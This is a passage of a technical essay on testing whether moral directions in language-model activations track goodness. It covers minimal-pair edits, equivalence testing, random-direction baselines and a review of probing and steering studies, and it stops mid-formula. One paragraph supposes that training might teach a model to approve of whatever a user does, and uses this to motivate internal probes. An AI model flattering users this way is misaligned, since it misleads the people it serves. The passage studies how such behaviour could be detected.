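If an edit raises the score by 2 at one word and nowhere else, the average over 40 words rises by only 0.05. Edits near the start of the text can also change the average more, because they can affect more positions. The table shows what would happen if every edit moved the score by 1 at each position it could affect, treating each word as one token.

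| Edit | Position of the edited word | Positions that can change | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Belief | 19 | 22 | 0.55 |
| Consent | 27 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Outcome | 31 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated event | 36 | 5 | 0.13 |

The nurse's name appears to matter four times as much as the patient's death, purely because it comes first.

Reading the final position avoids this, because the model has processed the whole text by then. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the final position with the average and the maximum over all positions. The final position worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social content and corporate governance. The maximum picks up brief signals but is sensitive to outliers. It is risky for minimal pairs, because an edit leaves it unchanged whenever some other word already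 has the highest score.

The word with the highest score does not reliably show where a concept appears in a text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined 148 documents that each contained the word for an emotion. The score on the matching emotion direction peaked at that word in only nine. Many of the peaks fell on contractions such as "don't" or on references to figures.

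A better solution is to measure the direction in both versions at the same token, after all the edits. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with safe and dangerous doses in place of X, and measured emotion directions at the punctuation mark just before the model's reply. The scores varied with the dose, which was the only part of the text that changed.

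But the activation at that position may reflect the coming reply as well as the scenario. Sofroniew and colleagues found that all 12 prompts in a separate set, from a child's first steps to a break-in, activated the direction for "loving". They think this fits the model's tendency to answer with empathy. A moral direction read there could likewise respond to how kindly the model is about to address the user. To reduce this risk, the tester can end every scenario with the same neutral sentence, such as "That is the whole account", and read the activation at its full stop.

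The reading position should also resemble the one that produced the direction. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's next move through a grid from its written reasoning. Probes trained on sentence-ending punctuation worked there but did poorly at other positions. If a direction comes from averaged activations, as Reblitz-Richardson's do, the tester can average over the shared closing sentence instead of reading only its full stop.

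### Choosing the layer on separate scenarios

A tester can choose a layer by rule of thumb. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Xu and colleagues used 65% depth to compare ethical frameworks and 90% depth to study conflicts between them. Trying every layer and keeping the best takes more work but finds a layer that suits the particular direction. In one of the two models that Dimofte and colleagues studied, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, while better positions raised it by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer. A tester with limited time may therefore gain more from trying several positions than from trying every layer.

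A direction tested at many layers has many chances to pass by luck. If a useless direction had a 5% chance of passing at each layer, and the 16 layers of a small model were independent, it would pass at one or more layers with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. Selecting the best layers can also inflate a result. Reblitz-Richardson reports that one measure of how far directions for moral dilemmas overlap with directions for the values in conflict was 0.074 at the best layers and 0.052 on average across all layers.

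The tester should therefore choose the layer and position with one group of base scenarios and run the test on another. All edited versions of a scenario must stay in the same group, and neither group should contain texts that were used to produce the direction.

The direction's stability is also worth checking. Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training pairs at random 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and compared each new direction with the original. The cosine similarity was mostly between 0.74 and 0.80 in the early layers and nearly always above 0.80 in the later layers. If retraining changes the direction a lot, a failed test may reflect the probe's small training set more than the model.

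### Why a non-significant shift does not show invariance

Suppose a tester changes the nurse's name in five scenarios and finds a mean shift of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.60. A standard test of whether the mean differs from zero gives p ≈ 0.21, which is not significant. But with only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 1.14, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

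Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. In a test of invariance, this mistake also makes a direction more likely to pass when the tester writes fewer pairs.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The tester first states a margin δ, the largest mean shift that is too small to matter. The procedure then tests two hypotheses, that the true mean shift is δ or more and that it is −δ or less. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the true mean lies between −δ and δ. For *n* independent pairs with mean shift *M* and standard deviation *SD*, the two test statistics are:

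t₁ = (M + δ) / (SD/√n)  and  t₂ = (M − δ) / (SD/√n)

With 100 pairs, the direction passes if t₁ is above 1.66 and t₂ is below −1.66. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains an easier way to get the same answer, which is to calculate the 90% confidence interval for the mean and check that all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

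A result can be significantly different from zero and still pass the equivalence test if the tester has measured a tiny shift very precisely. A result can also be neither significant nor equivalent, like the one from the five name changes, in which case the tester needs more pairs.

### Two directions that pass the same test

In this invented example, a tester measures two directions, A and B, on 100 relevant pairs and 100 irrelevant ones, each pair from a different base scenario. The tester has set a margin of 0.10. A relevant shift counts as positive if it goes the way the tester predicted. The calculations assume that the shifts are normally distributed.

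| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant pairs, mean shift (SD) | 0.90 (0.60) | 0.90 (0.60) |
| Irrelevant pairs, mean shift (SD) | 0.04 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.45) |
| 90% interval for the irrelevant mean | 0.015 to 0.065 | −0.075 to 0.075 |
| Size that 95% of irrelevant shifts stay below | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Relevant shifts above that size | 84% | 51% |

Both intervals lie within 0.10 of zero, so both directions pass the equivalence test. An ordinary significance test would favour B, because A's mean of 0.04 differs significantly from zero (p < 0.01) and B's does not.

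Yet A is the better direction. B's irrelevant shifts average zero only because the increases and decreases cancel out. Changing Anna to Maria might raise the score by 0.6 in one scenario and lower it by 0.6 in another. About half of B's relevant shifts are no larger than the shifts irrelevant edits sometimes produce. A tester who sees a shift of 0.8 on B therefore can't be confident that a morally relevant detail changed. On A, a shift of 0.8 would be far outside the usual range for irrelevant edits.

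B's spread is a real effect, not noise. Unlike a model's verdicts, its activations for a fixed text are the same on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. So if a new name moves the score by 0.6, the direction is responding to that name in that scenario.

A high correlation between the original and edited scores can also hide the problem. If the edited scenarios have the same spread of scores as the originals, B's standard deviation of 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.90 (0.45² ≈ 2 × (1 − 0.90)), compared with about 0.99 for A.

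Research on steering shows that averages can hide opposite effects. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering had the intended effect on average across the datasets, but 29% to 43% of individual examples moved the opposite way. Those experiments measured the model's answers rather than scores on a direction, but a tester who looks only at mean shifts in scores could miss the same pattern.

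The tester should therefore report the whole distribution of shifts, or at least the standard deviation and the last two rows of the table. Reporting the results for changes to names, wording and sentence order separately also helps, because a steady response to one kind of edit can disappear in an average over several kinds. Crossing the features, as described earlier, can show whether the response to a name depends on the rest of the scenario.

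### Pairs that share a base scenario

The example used a different scenario for every irrelevant pair. In practice, a tester is more likely to make several edits to each scenario, and pairs that share a scenario are weaker evidence than pairs from different scenarios.

When each scenario has *m* pairs, and the shifts of two pairs from the same scenario have correlation ρ, the standard error of the mean grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If B's 100 irrelevant pairs came from 25 scenarios with four edits each, and ρ were 0.5, the factor would be √2.5 ≈ 1.58, and B's 90% interval would widen to about −0.12 to 0.12. B would no longer pass, but A still would.

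Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found an even larger effect in ordinary tests of language models. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A simple way to allow for the grouping is to resample whole scenarios. The tester draws at random from the 25 scenarios 25 times, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs from each scenario drawn, and computes the mean shift. After the tester does this 10,000 times, the range containing the middle 90% of the means serves as a 90% confidence interval. Such intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few scenarios. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly warns that standard formulas for confidence intervals can fail with small or grouped sets of questions.

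### Would a random direction do as well?

Almost any edit changes the activations in many ways at once, so even a random direction will show some shift. The tester needs to know how well random directions do on the same pairs before taking a good result seriously.

Picking each random direction evenly from all possible ones makes the comparison too easy, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and even sampling doesn't reflect this. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed a small model's activations along different kinds of random direction and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Evenly chosen directions had less effect than directions matched to the way real activations vary. They made each matched direction by subtracting one artificial activation from another, both generated with the same average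 and covariance as real ones. Subtracting two real activations from unrelated texts worked almost identically and is simpler.

A tester can generate 1,000 matched directions this way, divide each one's scores by its own standard deviation over the base scenarios, and run the full test on all of them. A's 84% is unimpressive if 300 of them separate relevant from irrelevant edits as well as A does, but chance is an unlikely explanation if only two do. If the tester searched across layers to choose A's, they should run the same search for each random direction.

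Random directions can also reveal faults unrelated to the direction under test. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations*, random directions peaked on uninformative parts of the text more often than the emotion directions did, so some of these peaks came from the activations themselves. But outperforming random directions is only weak evidence that a direction tracks morality, since a direction for emotional tone could outperform them too.

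### Edits that move everything

Even edits that each replace a single word can change the activations by very different amounts, and the ones that change them more will produce larger shifts on most directions. The cosine between the direction and the change in activation corrects for this. Writing Δh for h(x′) − h(x), and |Δh| for its length:

cosine = w·Δh / (|w| × |Δh|)

Suppose *w* has length 1. A consent edit changes the activation by a vector of length 20 and its projection onto *w* by 2, while a name edit changes them by 5 and 0.5. The projection shifts four times as much for the consent edit, but only because that edit changes the activation four times as much. The cosine is 0.10 in both cases, so the direction is equally aligned with both changes.

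The tester should report both the shift and the cosine, because an edit that hardly changes the activation can have a high cosine and still be too small to matter.

Cosines between activations can also mislead, because a few dimensions may have far larger or more variable values than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a handful of these "rogue" dimensions largely determined how similar any two activations appeared. Subtracting the original activation from the edited one helps by removing what they have in common, but the tester should still compare the cosine with those of the matched random directions instead of assuming that 0.10 is high or low.

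The average cosine over many pairs measures how consistently one kind of edit changes the model's internal state. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls this directional agreement and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where it was high. In that study, the direction was the average of the same changes it was compared with, which automatically raises the cosine. If 100 changes of equal length are at right angles to one another, each still has a cosine of 1/√100 = 0.10 with their average. Testing a direction on pairs that were not used to compute it avoids this.

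### Setting the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result. A and B both pass with a margin of 0.10, only A passes with 0.07, and neither passes with 0.05. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) also found that small changes in the margin greatly changed how many comparisons passed in tests of automatic scoring methods.

Researchers have justified their margins in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe and set the margin at twice the variation it had allowed between the best layers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because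 the differences that mattered were between 30 and 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7.

For a moral direction, the best starting point for setting the margin is the size of the relevant shifts, as in the study of response drift. If relevant edits shift the score by about 0.90 in the scenarios set aside for choosing the layer, the tester might set the margin at a tenth of that, or 0.09. Basing the margin on the spread of the irrelevant shifts would be a mistake, because a more erratic direction would then get a wider margin, and B's would be three times A's.

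A narrower margin also requires more pairs. By Lakens's formula, a direction whose true mean shift is zero has an 80% chance of passing with about 8.6 × (SD/δ)² pairs. With a margin δ of 0.10, that is 20 pairs for a direction whose shifts vary as little as A's and 174 for one whose shifts vary as much as B's. With 100 pairs, a direction like B would pass less than half the time, even if its true mean shift were zero.

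*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that fixed margins are so hard to justify that researchers should instead report the smallest margin their data support. That margin is about 0.065 for A and about 0.075 for B. Anyone who uses the direction can compare these margins with the largest shift they would accept.

Critics object that a margin calculated this way always produces a pass. One of them, Ng, adds that an exact repeat of the experiment would fail to meet the same margin about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a reliable upper limit on the effect is more useful to someone making a decision than a pass or fail at an arbitrary threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from the data but treats them as ruling out larger effects, not as showing equivalence, and calls a result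 inconclusive when the margin is too wide to be useful. Someone testing a moral direction can fix a margin in advance to decide whether the direction passes, and also report the smallest supported margin for readers who would have chosen a different one.

None of these margins would detect B's main fault, because they all apply to the mean. The tester also needs a limit for individual shifts and can base it on how the direction will be used. Suppose a researcher wants to rank pairs of acts whose scores usually differ by 0.5. An irrelevant edit that lowers the better act's score by more than 0.5 reverses the ranking. This would happen for about 13% of irrelevant edits with B and fewer than one in a thousand with A. The tester could require in advance that at least 95% of irrelevant shifts be smaller than 0.5, which A would meet easily and B would not.

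## What tests on directions inside language models have found

No published study seems to have tested one moral direction with both relevant and irrelevant edits to the same scenarios, but several have done part of this. Some compare moral text with other kinds of text, one varies whether a side effect is good or bad, and one rewords scenarios without changing the facts. The study closest to a full test varies both the verdict and how the question is asked, but it uses different scenarios instead of edited ones. All of these studies used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the best current models.

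### Moral content and goodness

Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs of moral and matched neutral sentences, 40 for each of six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. Probes trained on the pairs gave one direction for each concern. At a middle layer, the six directions had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.26. Six directions for non-moral concepts such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, built the same way, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore share a component that the others lack.

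That component could be moral content rather than goodness. Suppose activations had only two axes, one for moral content and one for goodness. A neutral sentence sits at (0, 0), a kind act at (1, 1) and a cruel act at (1, −1). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one group of sentences' average activation from another's. If half the moral sentences are kind and half are cruel, their average is (1, 0). Subtracting the neutral average leaves (1, 0), which points along moral content alone. The table shows the scores for this direction and two others.

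| How the direction is computed | Kind act | Neutral sentence | Cruel act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and cruel acts minus neutral sentences | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cruel acts minus neutral sentences | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kind acts minus cruel acts | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A direction built by contrasting examples with neutral text can give kindness and cruelty the same score, or give kindness the same score as a remark about the weather. Only a direction built from the contrast between kind and cruel acts places the remark about the weather between kindness and cruelty.

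An experiment on factual questions shows the same problem in real activations. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed two directions in each of three small models. For one, they subtracted the activation for a question with no answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. At the layers they selected, this direction picked the right answer out of four only 26% to 35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead raised this to between 45% and 67%. The weaker direction mostly registered that an answer was present. (At a deeper layer of one model, the two directions almost coincided and both did fairly well.)

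In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, a closer comparison than neutral text. In each of 14 models, they subtracted the average activation for these breaches from the average for moral violations, using about 200 scenarios of each kind. Both groups involve breaking a norm, so the subtraction removes norm-breaking in general. The resulting direction might distinguish cruelty from bad table manners, but it was not constructed to distinguish cruelty from kindness.

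They then projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. At the layer with the widest separation, a labelled post outscored the convention baseline more than 55% of the time for every concern in all seven models without instruction training. That threshold is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The sign of the difference also depended on the layer. In the smaller Llama model, labelled posts scored below the baseline at 33% of layers before instruction training and 4% after.

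Neither study changes one fact in a scenario and holds the rest fixed, so we don't yet know whether these directions respond to morally relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. But Reblitz-Richardson's results support comparing pairs. The authority and loyalty probes, trained on short statements, were close to useless at classifying longer moral dilemmas as moral or neutral. Yet the moral text scored higher than its neutral match in over 95% of pairs for every concern. Scores had shifted between the short statements and the longer dilemmas, which made a fixed cutoff unreliable, but the shift cancels out when one text's score is subtracted from its match's.

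Directions with the same name can also differ greatly. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 vignettes by other researchers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the old and new directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, so a tester learns little about one "authority" direction by checking another.

### Changing the side effect

One study comes close to testing morally relevant changes. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the Knobe effect in three models, using 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and does not care. The models rated how intentionally the agent caused the side effect, from 0 to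 10.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harmful side effects. Fine-tuning here means the further training that makes a model follow instructions rather than just continue text.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After replacing activations at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

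In an earlier experiment with 22 people and some of the same scenarios, the difference was 3.15.

Raimondi and colleagues also compared activations at the end of the prompt, where the wording is the same in every scenario. Before fine-tuning, the average activations for harmful and helpful side effects were nearly alike at every layer. Afterwards they differed clearly in the middle and later layers. A direction for the badness of outcomes should respond to switching between harmful and helpful side effects, but the study didn't test irrelevant edits, so we can't tell whether the same layers would have responded as strongly to a new name. The researchers also took the absolute value of each difference, which shows where activations differ but discards the signs needed to form a direction.

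For the last column of the table, the researchers ran each scenario through the model as it was before fine-tuning, copied its activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish processing the scenario. At the layer where this worked best, the Knobe effect almost vanished. They concluded that the effect is located in a small set of layers.

I think the experiment shows less than that. Everything the fine-tuned model computes after the replaced layer depends on the copied activations, so the swap also undoes the fine-tuning of every earlier layer. The effect could have built up gradually over all these layers. A gap of zero could also mean that the combined model no longer distinguishes the two kinds of scenario. On average, models altered this way did about as well as before on four general tests, although Mistral's score on a truthfulness test fell from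 56% to 46%.

### Changing only the wording

Xu and colleagues tested paraphrasing, which is one kind of morally irrelevant change. They report a low correlation between their probes' predictions for original and reworded scenarios but give no figure, so it is hard to say how badly the probes failed. They also did not test morally relevant changes. The directions might still be of some use if changing the facts of a scenario moved the predictions far more than rewording did.

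In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of moral question work on another. They trained probes on five parts of the ETHICS collection (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense) in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and tested each probe on the other parts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on deontology classified 67% of the virtue scenarios correctly. One trained on common sense classified only 51% of the justice scenarios correctly, where guessing gives about 50%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models do not reduce ethics to a single line from good to bad.

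Differences between the tasks could explain the poor transfer more simply. In the common-sense task, the question is whether an act is morally acceptable, but in the virtue task, it is whether a behaviour reflects a given trait. "Yes" is the right answer both for a kind act paired with "kind" and for a cruel act paired with "cruel". Even a perfect direction for goodness would do badly on the virtue task, because the answer does not depend on how good the act is. In the utilitarian task, the label marks which of two scenarios, A or B, is better. Poor transfer between these tasks is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction for goodness.

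A fairer test would keep the question the same and change the scenario. A tester could take a direction from pairs about harm and measure its response to pairs about consent, ending every prompt with the same words. If the direction responded to both kinds of pair but not to rewording of the scenarios, differences in the question could not explain the result.

### Varying the verdict and the question together

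*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to a full test. Shi used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and took scenarios from ETHICS, Moral Stories and a third collection. Some scenarios describe acceptable acts and others unacceptable ones. Shi followed each scenario with a question about whether the act is acceptable, judged either by a stated rule or by the act's effects on people. Shi then trained one probe to predict the verdict label and another to predict the type of question.

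In the Qwen model, scores on the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.856 with the verdict label and 0.022 with the type of question. When two groups are the same size, the difference between their means, in standard deviations, is twice the correlation. The mean scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts were therefore about 1.7 standard deviations apart, while those for the two types of question were about 0.04 apart. The other two models gave similar results. We would hope to see this large response to a moral difference and almost none to a change in framing.

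Several problems weigh against counting it as a pass. The correlations come from the 720 examples that Shi used to train the probes, and each probe had 3,584 weights. Both probes classified every item correctly in a separate test set from the same collections, but simple classifiers that only counted words and phrases also identified the type of question perfectly there. On 32 newly written items, those classifiers fell to chance or below, the question probe fell to 59%, and a hand-made keyword detector scored 75%. This comparison did not cover the verdict probe, so we don't know how much that probe relies on vocabulary.

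The acceptable and unacceptable acts also come from different scenarios, so they may differ in topic, emotional tone or length as well as in moral standing, and the correlation can't separate these differences. A correlation near zero doesn't show that each score stays the same when the question changes, since increases in some scenarios could cancel decreases in others.

It is also debatable whether changing the question is an irrelevant edit. The act stays the same, so a direction for how wrong the act is should not respond. But in ten of Shi's scenarios the correct answer depends on the question, as it might when a rule forbids something that does people good. In those scenarios, a direction for the correct answer should respond to the change. A tester would have to choose which of the two the direction is meant to represent before calling either result a failure.

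### What happens when researchers push along the directions

Even if a direction's score changes in the right places, the model may make no use of it. Steering can show whether it does.

Xu and colleagues found that steering along their probes' directions changed whether a model chose option A or option B, but did not make its ethical choices more accurate. This is roughly what we should expect for the utilitarian probe, because its training labels recorded whether the better option was A or B, so its direction may have represented "the answer is A".

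Yu and colleagues had more success when they steered each of their 14 models along five directions and gave the models a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations, agreement with statements about the relevant concern rose steadily as they added more of the direction. So these directions influence how the models answer questions about morality. But a model that agrees more with statements about care might still judge a case the same way whether or not the patient consented, and the questionnaire would not detect this.

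Shi's results show that a direction can affect a model's verdict even if it doesn't represent the verdict. On acceptable acts, subtracting the verdict direction cut the odds of the answer "acceptable" to about a third of their earlier value. Adding the direction for the type of question at the same strength had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about nine, although scores on this direction had almost nothing to do with the verdict. Removing the two directions from the activations had almost no selective effect on the model's judgements, which suggests that the model also carries the information elsewhere.

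Steering along almost any direction has some effect, so steering needs a comparison with random directions, just as scoring does. At a lower strength, Shi's direction for the type of question moved the verdict by 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, while two random directions moved it by 0.8 and 0.6. The difference is real, but without the comparison a researcher would have attributed the whole 1.7 to Shi's direction. Reblitz-Richardson also reports steering effects, but calls them preliminary because the experiment had no random directions.

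### Does a direction add anything to the model's own answer?

If a moral direction only predicts the answer a model would give to a direct question, the tester could ask the question instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusal, which the model's activations must encode because they produce it, from correctness, which also depends on the world and which the model need not represent. In that study, activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than features of the question did, a difference within the noise.

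Similarly, if a model is about to call Anna's act wrong, its late activations must represent that verdict, whether or not they also represent the act's actual wrongness. A direction that a tester reads just before the answer may therefore track only what the model is about to say.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much a probe adds to reading a model's answer in logic, where the right answers are known. They showed models 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from the stated premises. Half did, and the others each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, much as in a minimal pair. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, yet a probe on its activations scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

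Most of that information was already in the model's output. Before answering, a model computes a score for each possible next word, and the margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The margin was higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. The model always said "yes" because every margin was above zero, and raising the cutoff increased its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe added almost nothing, reaching 98.9% compared with 98.0% for the margin.

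The margin is a score on a direction, which comes from the weights that the model uses to compute "yes" and "no" at its last layer. A tester can run the minimal-pair test on it without a probe or labelled examples. The tester would ask the model, after each version of Anna's case, whether she acted wrongly, and measure how far the margin moves. If a moral direction separates relevant from irrelevant edits no better than this margin does, there is little reason to prefer the moral direction.

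Armstrong and colleagues report a much larger advantage for directions. On factual questions, their directions were up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the model's own ranking of the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a direction derived from 50 labelled examples identified the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for the model's ranking.

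But they ranked the answers by the probability the model assigned to their wording, which can penalise a correct answer for being phrased unusually. The margin avoids this because the model is given a candidate answer and then outputs "yes" or "no". The direction may also reflect how correct answers in that test are typically worded, since it was derived from 50 examples. A direction from ordinary factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, which fits this explanation, although Armstrong and colleagues think that models represent the two kinds of correctness separately. I therefore find the comparison by Villuri and colleagues more informative.

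The moral studies leave the same question open. In Shi's test set, the Qwen model's answers matched the benchmark's verdicts only 61% of the time, while the verdict probe matched all of them. That could mean the model represents moral distinctions it does not express, or that the probe learned cues in the benchmark's wording. The model's cutoff may also have been badly placed, like that of the model that always answered "yes". Qwen classified acceptable acts as acceptable only 18% of the time when the question was about their effects. Ranking the scenarios by margin would show how much of the gap between the model's answers and the probe's comes from the cutoff.

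Xu and colleagues found that models gave less consistent answers to scenarios on which the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. Competing moral considerations might make the answers less stable, but hard scenarios could also cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency. Xu and colleagues say they still need to control for difficulty and the margin.

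A direction would be most useful if a model represented a moral difference that its answer didn't show. For example, if training had taught a model to approve of whatever the user did, the margin would hardly change when the patient withdrew consent, but the reading along a good moral direction still would. According to Villuri and colleagues, the sign of such a case is that the probe ranks the items well while the margin does no better than chance. They did not find a case that extreme in their logic tests. In a navigation task that the model could only partly solve, however, the probe was right 70% of the time and the margin 59%, so a direction can sometimes recover information that is lost in the answer.

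## Other properties that could explain a pass

A direction could respond to edits to intent, consequences and consent, ignore new names and wording, and do better than the matched random directions while tracking something other than goodness. It could track harm, unpleasant content, illegality, disapproval or blame, since these often accompany wrongdoing. It could also track refusal, since developers train models to refuse to help with wrongdoing.

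The rival property can even be unrelated to morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, computed a direction for good grammar in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from sentences such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". They then scored 68 sentences in which moral content and grammar varied independently. The sentences described acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. At one layer, the moral content affected the grammar scores more than the grammatical errors did. Such a direction might well pass a minimal-pair test of goodness, because it responds to moral content and a morally irrelevant change, such as replacing Anna with Maria, adds no grammatical errors.

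### Pairs that separate goodness from its rivals

For each rival, the tester needs a pair on which it and goodness make different predictions. The arrows show the edits.

| Rival | Pair | Rival's score | Goodness score | Label needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | On a dreary → glorious morning, Viktor stole a blind man's rent money | Rises | No change | Relevance |
| Expected harm | Paul screamed as Lena cut off his crushed toe. He had requested → refused the operation | Little change | Changes | Relevance |
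| Legality | The law let anyone beat a runaway servant and forbade anyone to feed one. Jan beat → fed a runaway | Falls | Rises | Sign |
| Social approval | Marta fed a family of outcasts. Her neighbours praised → condemned her for it | Falls | No change | Relevance |
| Blame | Oskar gave a stranger a biscuit → kidney | No change | Changes | Relevance |
| Refusal | Mira showed her bomb-disposal trainees how to wire a doorbell → bomb | Rises | No change | Relevance |

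Five of the pairs need only relevance labels, because in each of them either goodness or its rival should stay the same. To use the pair about Viktor, for example, the tester only has to accept that fine weather doesn't make theft better or worse. The pair about the runaway sets goodness against legality, so it needs the sign label that feeding the runaway is better than beating him. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it is a stronger premise than a relevance label.

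The stronger premise is useful when a direction mixes goodness with another property, such as pleasantness. In the example of the painful operation, the tester could write that Paul screamed throughout if he had requested it and slept peacefully if he had refused it. The refused operation is then more pleasant but the requested one is morally better, so the sign of the shift shows which property affects the score more. This version changes two facts at once, and the tester has to judge that the missing consent matters more than the pain.

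Some of the relevance labels are also disputable. Someone who thinks the community decides what is right and wrong will expect the neighbours' condemnation to matter. The pair about Oskar works only for a direction that is supposed to track goodness in general, because neither gift is wrong and a direction for wrongness should score them the same. Each pair also tests only one rival explanation. Changing "beat" to "fed" makes the scene more pleasant as well as less lawful, so a direction for tone would pass that pair.

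Tone is especially hard to separate from goodness. In Cho and colleagues' original sentences, Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of pleasantness and morality had a correlation of 1.00. To weaken the link, the researchers used stories in which good people had bad luck and bad people had good luck. In one story, a stallholder who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after an old man who has overpaid by twenty. In another, a stallholder who has sold out by noon puts the extra money in the till. Claude rated both stories 5.0 for pleasantness, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. Even so, the correlation across the whole set fell only to 0.57.

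Tone can also produce effects that look moral. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports that adding an emotion to a situation reversed up to 20% of models' yes-or-no moral judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible. Cho and colleagues asked models to rate the value of objects in the background of a scene, and many gave higher ratings when someone nearby was doing something good. The researchers then replaced the acts with morally neutral events, such as the first warm day after winter or the discovery of a dead rat behind a cupboard. In eight of 19 models, the pleasantness of the event still correlated significantly with the rating.

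### Removing the rival directions

The pairs in the table show whether a direction responds to a rival. A four-step removal test estimates how much of the direction's response to the original pairs depends on that rival.

1. For each rival, write pairs that change it and leave goodness alone, and compute a direction from them at the same layer and position as the moral direction. For harm, the pairs could describe landslides, which hurt people without anyone doing wrong.
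2. Subtract from the moral direction the part that lies along the rival direction.
3. Score the relevant pairs again without rescaling, and divide the new average shift by the old one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with matched random directions in place of the rivals.

If *w* is the moral direction and *r* is a rival direction of length one, the second step is:

w′ = w − (w·r) r

Suppose activations had only two axes, goodness and tone. Let *w* be (0.6, 0.8) and *r* be (0, 1), and suppose a consent edit changes the activation by (2, 1). The original shift along *w* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Subtracting the component of *w* along *r* gives *w′* = (0.6, 0), which reduces the shift to 1.2, or 60% of the original. If *w* had been a direction for tone alone, the subtraction would have left no shift.

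A large drop may mean that the moral direction depended on the rival, or that the rival direction also tracks goodness, as the grammar direction did even though it came from sentences about going to the store. The tester can check for the second by scoring the rival direction on pairs like the two stallholders, which match in pleasantness. If a supposed tone direction separates them, it tracks more than tone, and removing it will make the moral direction look worse than it is.

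A more thorough method changes the activations instead of the direction. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing everything a linear probe could use to predict a label, while changing the activations as little as possible. When the label *z* is known for every text (say, 1 for pleasant and 0 for unpleasant), the new activation is:

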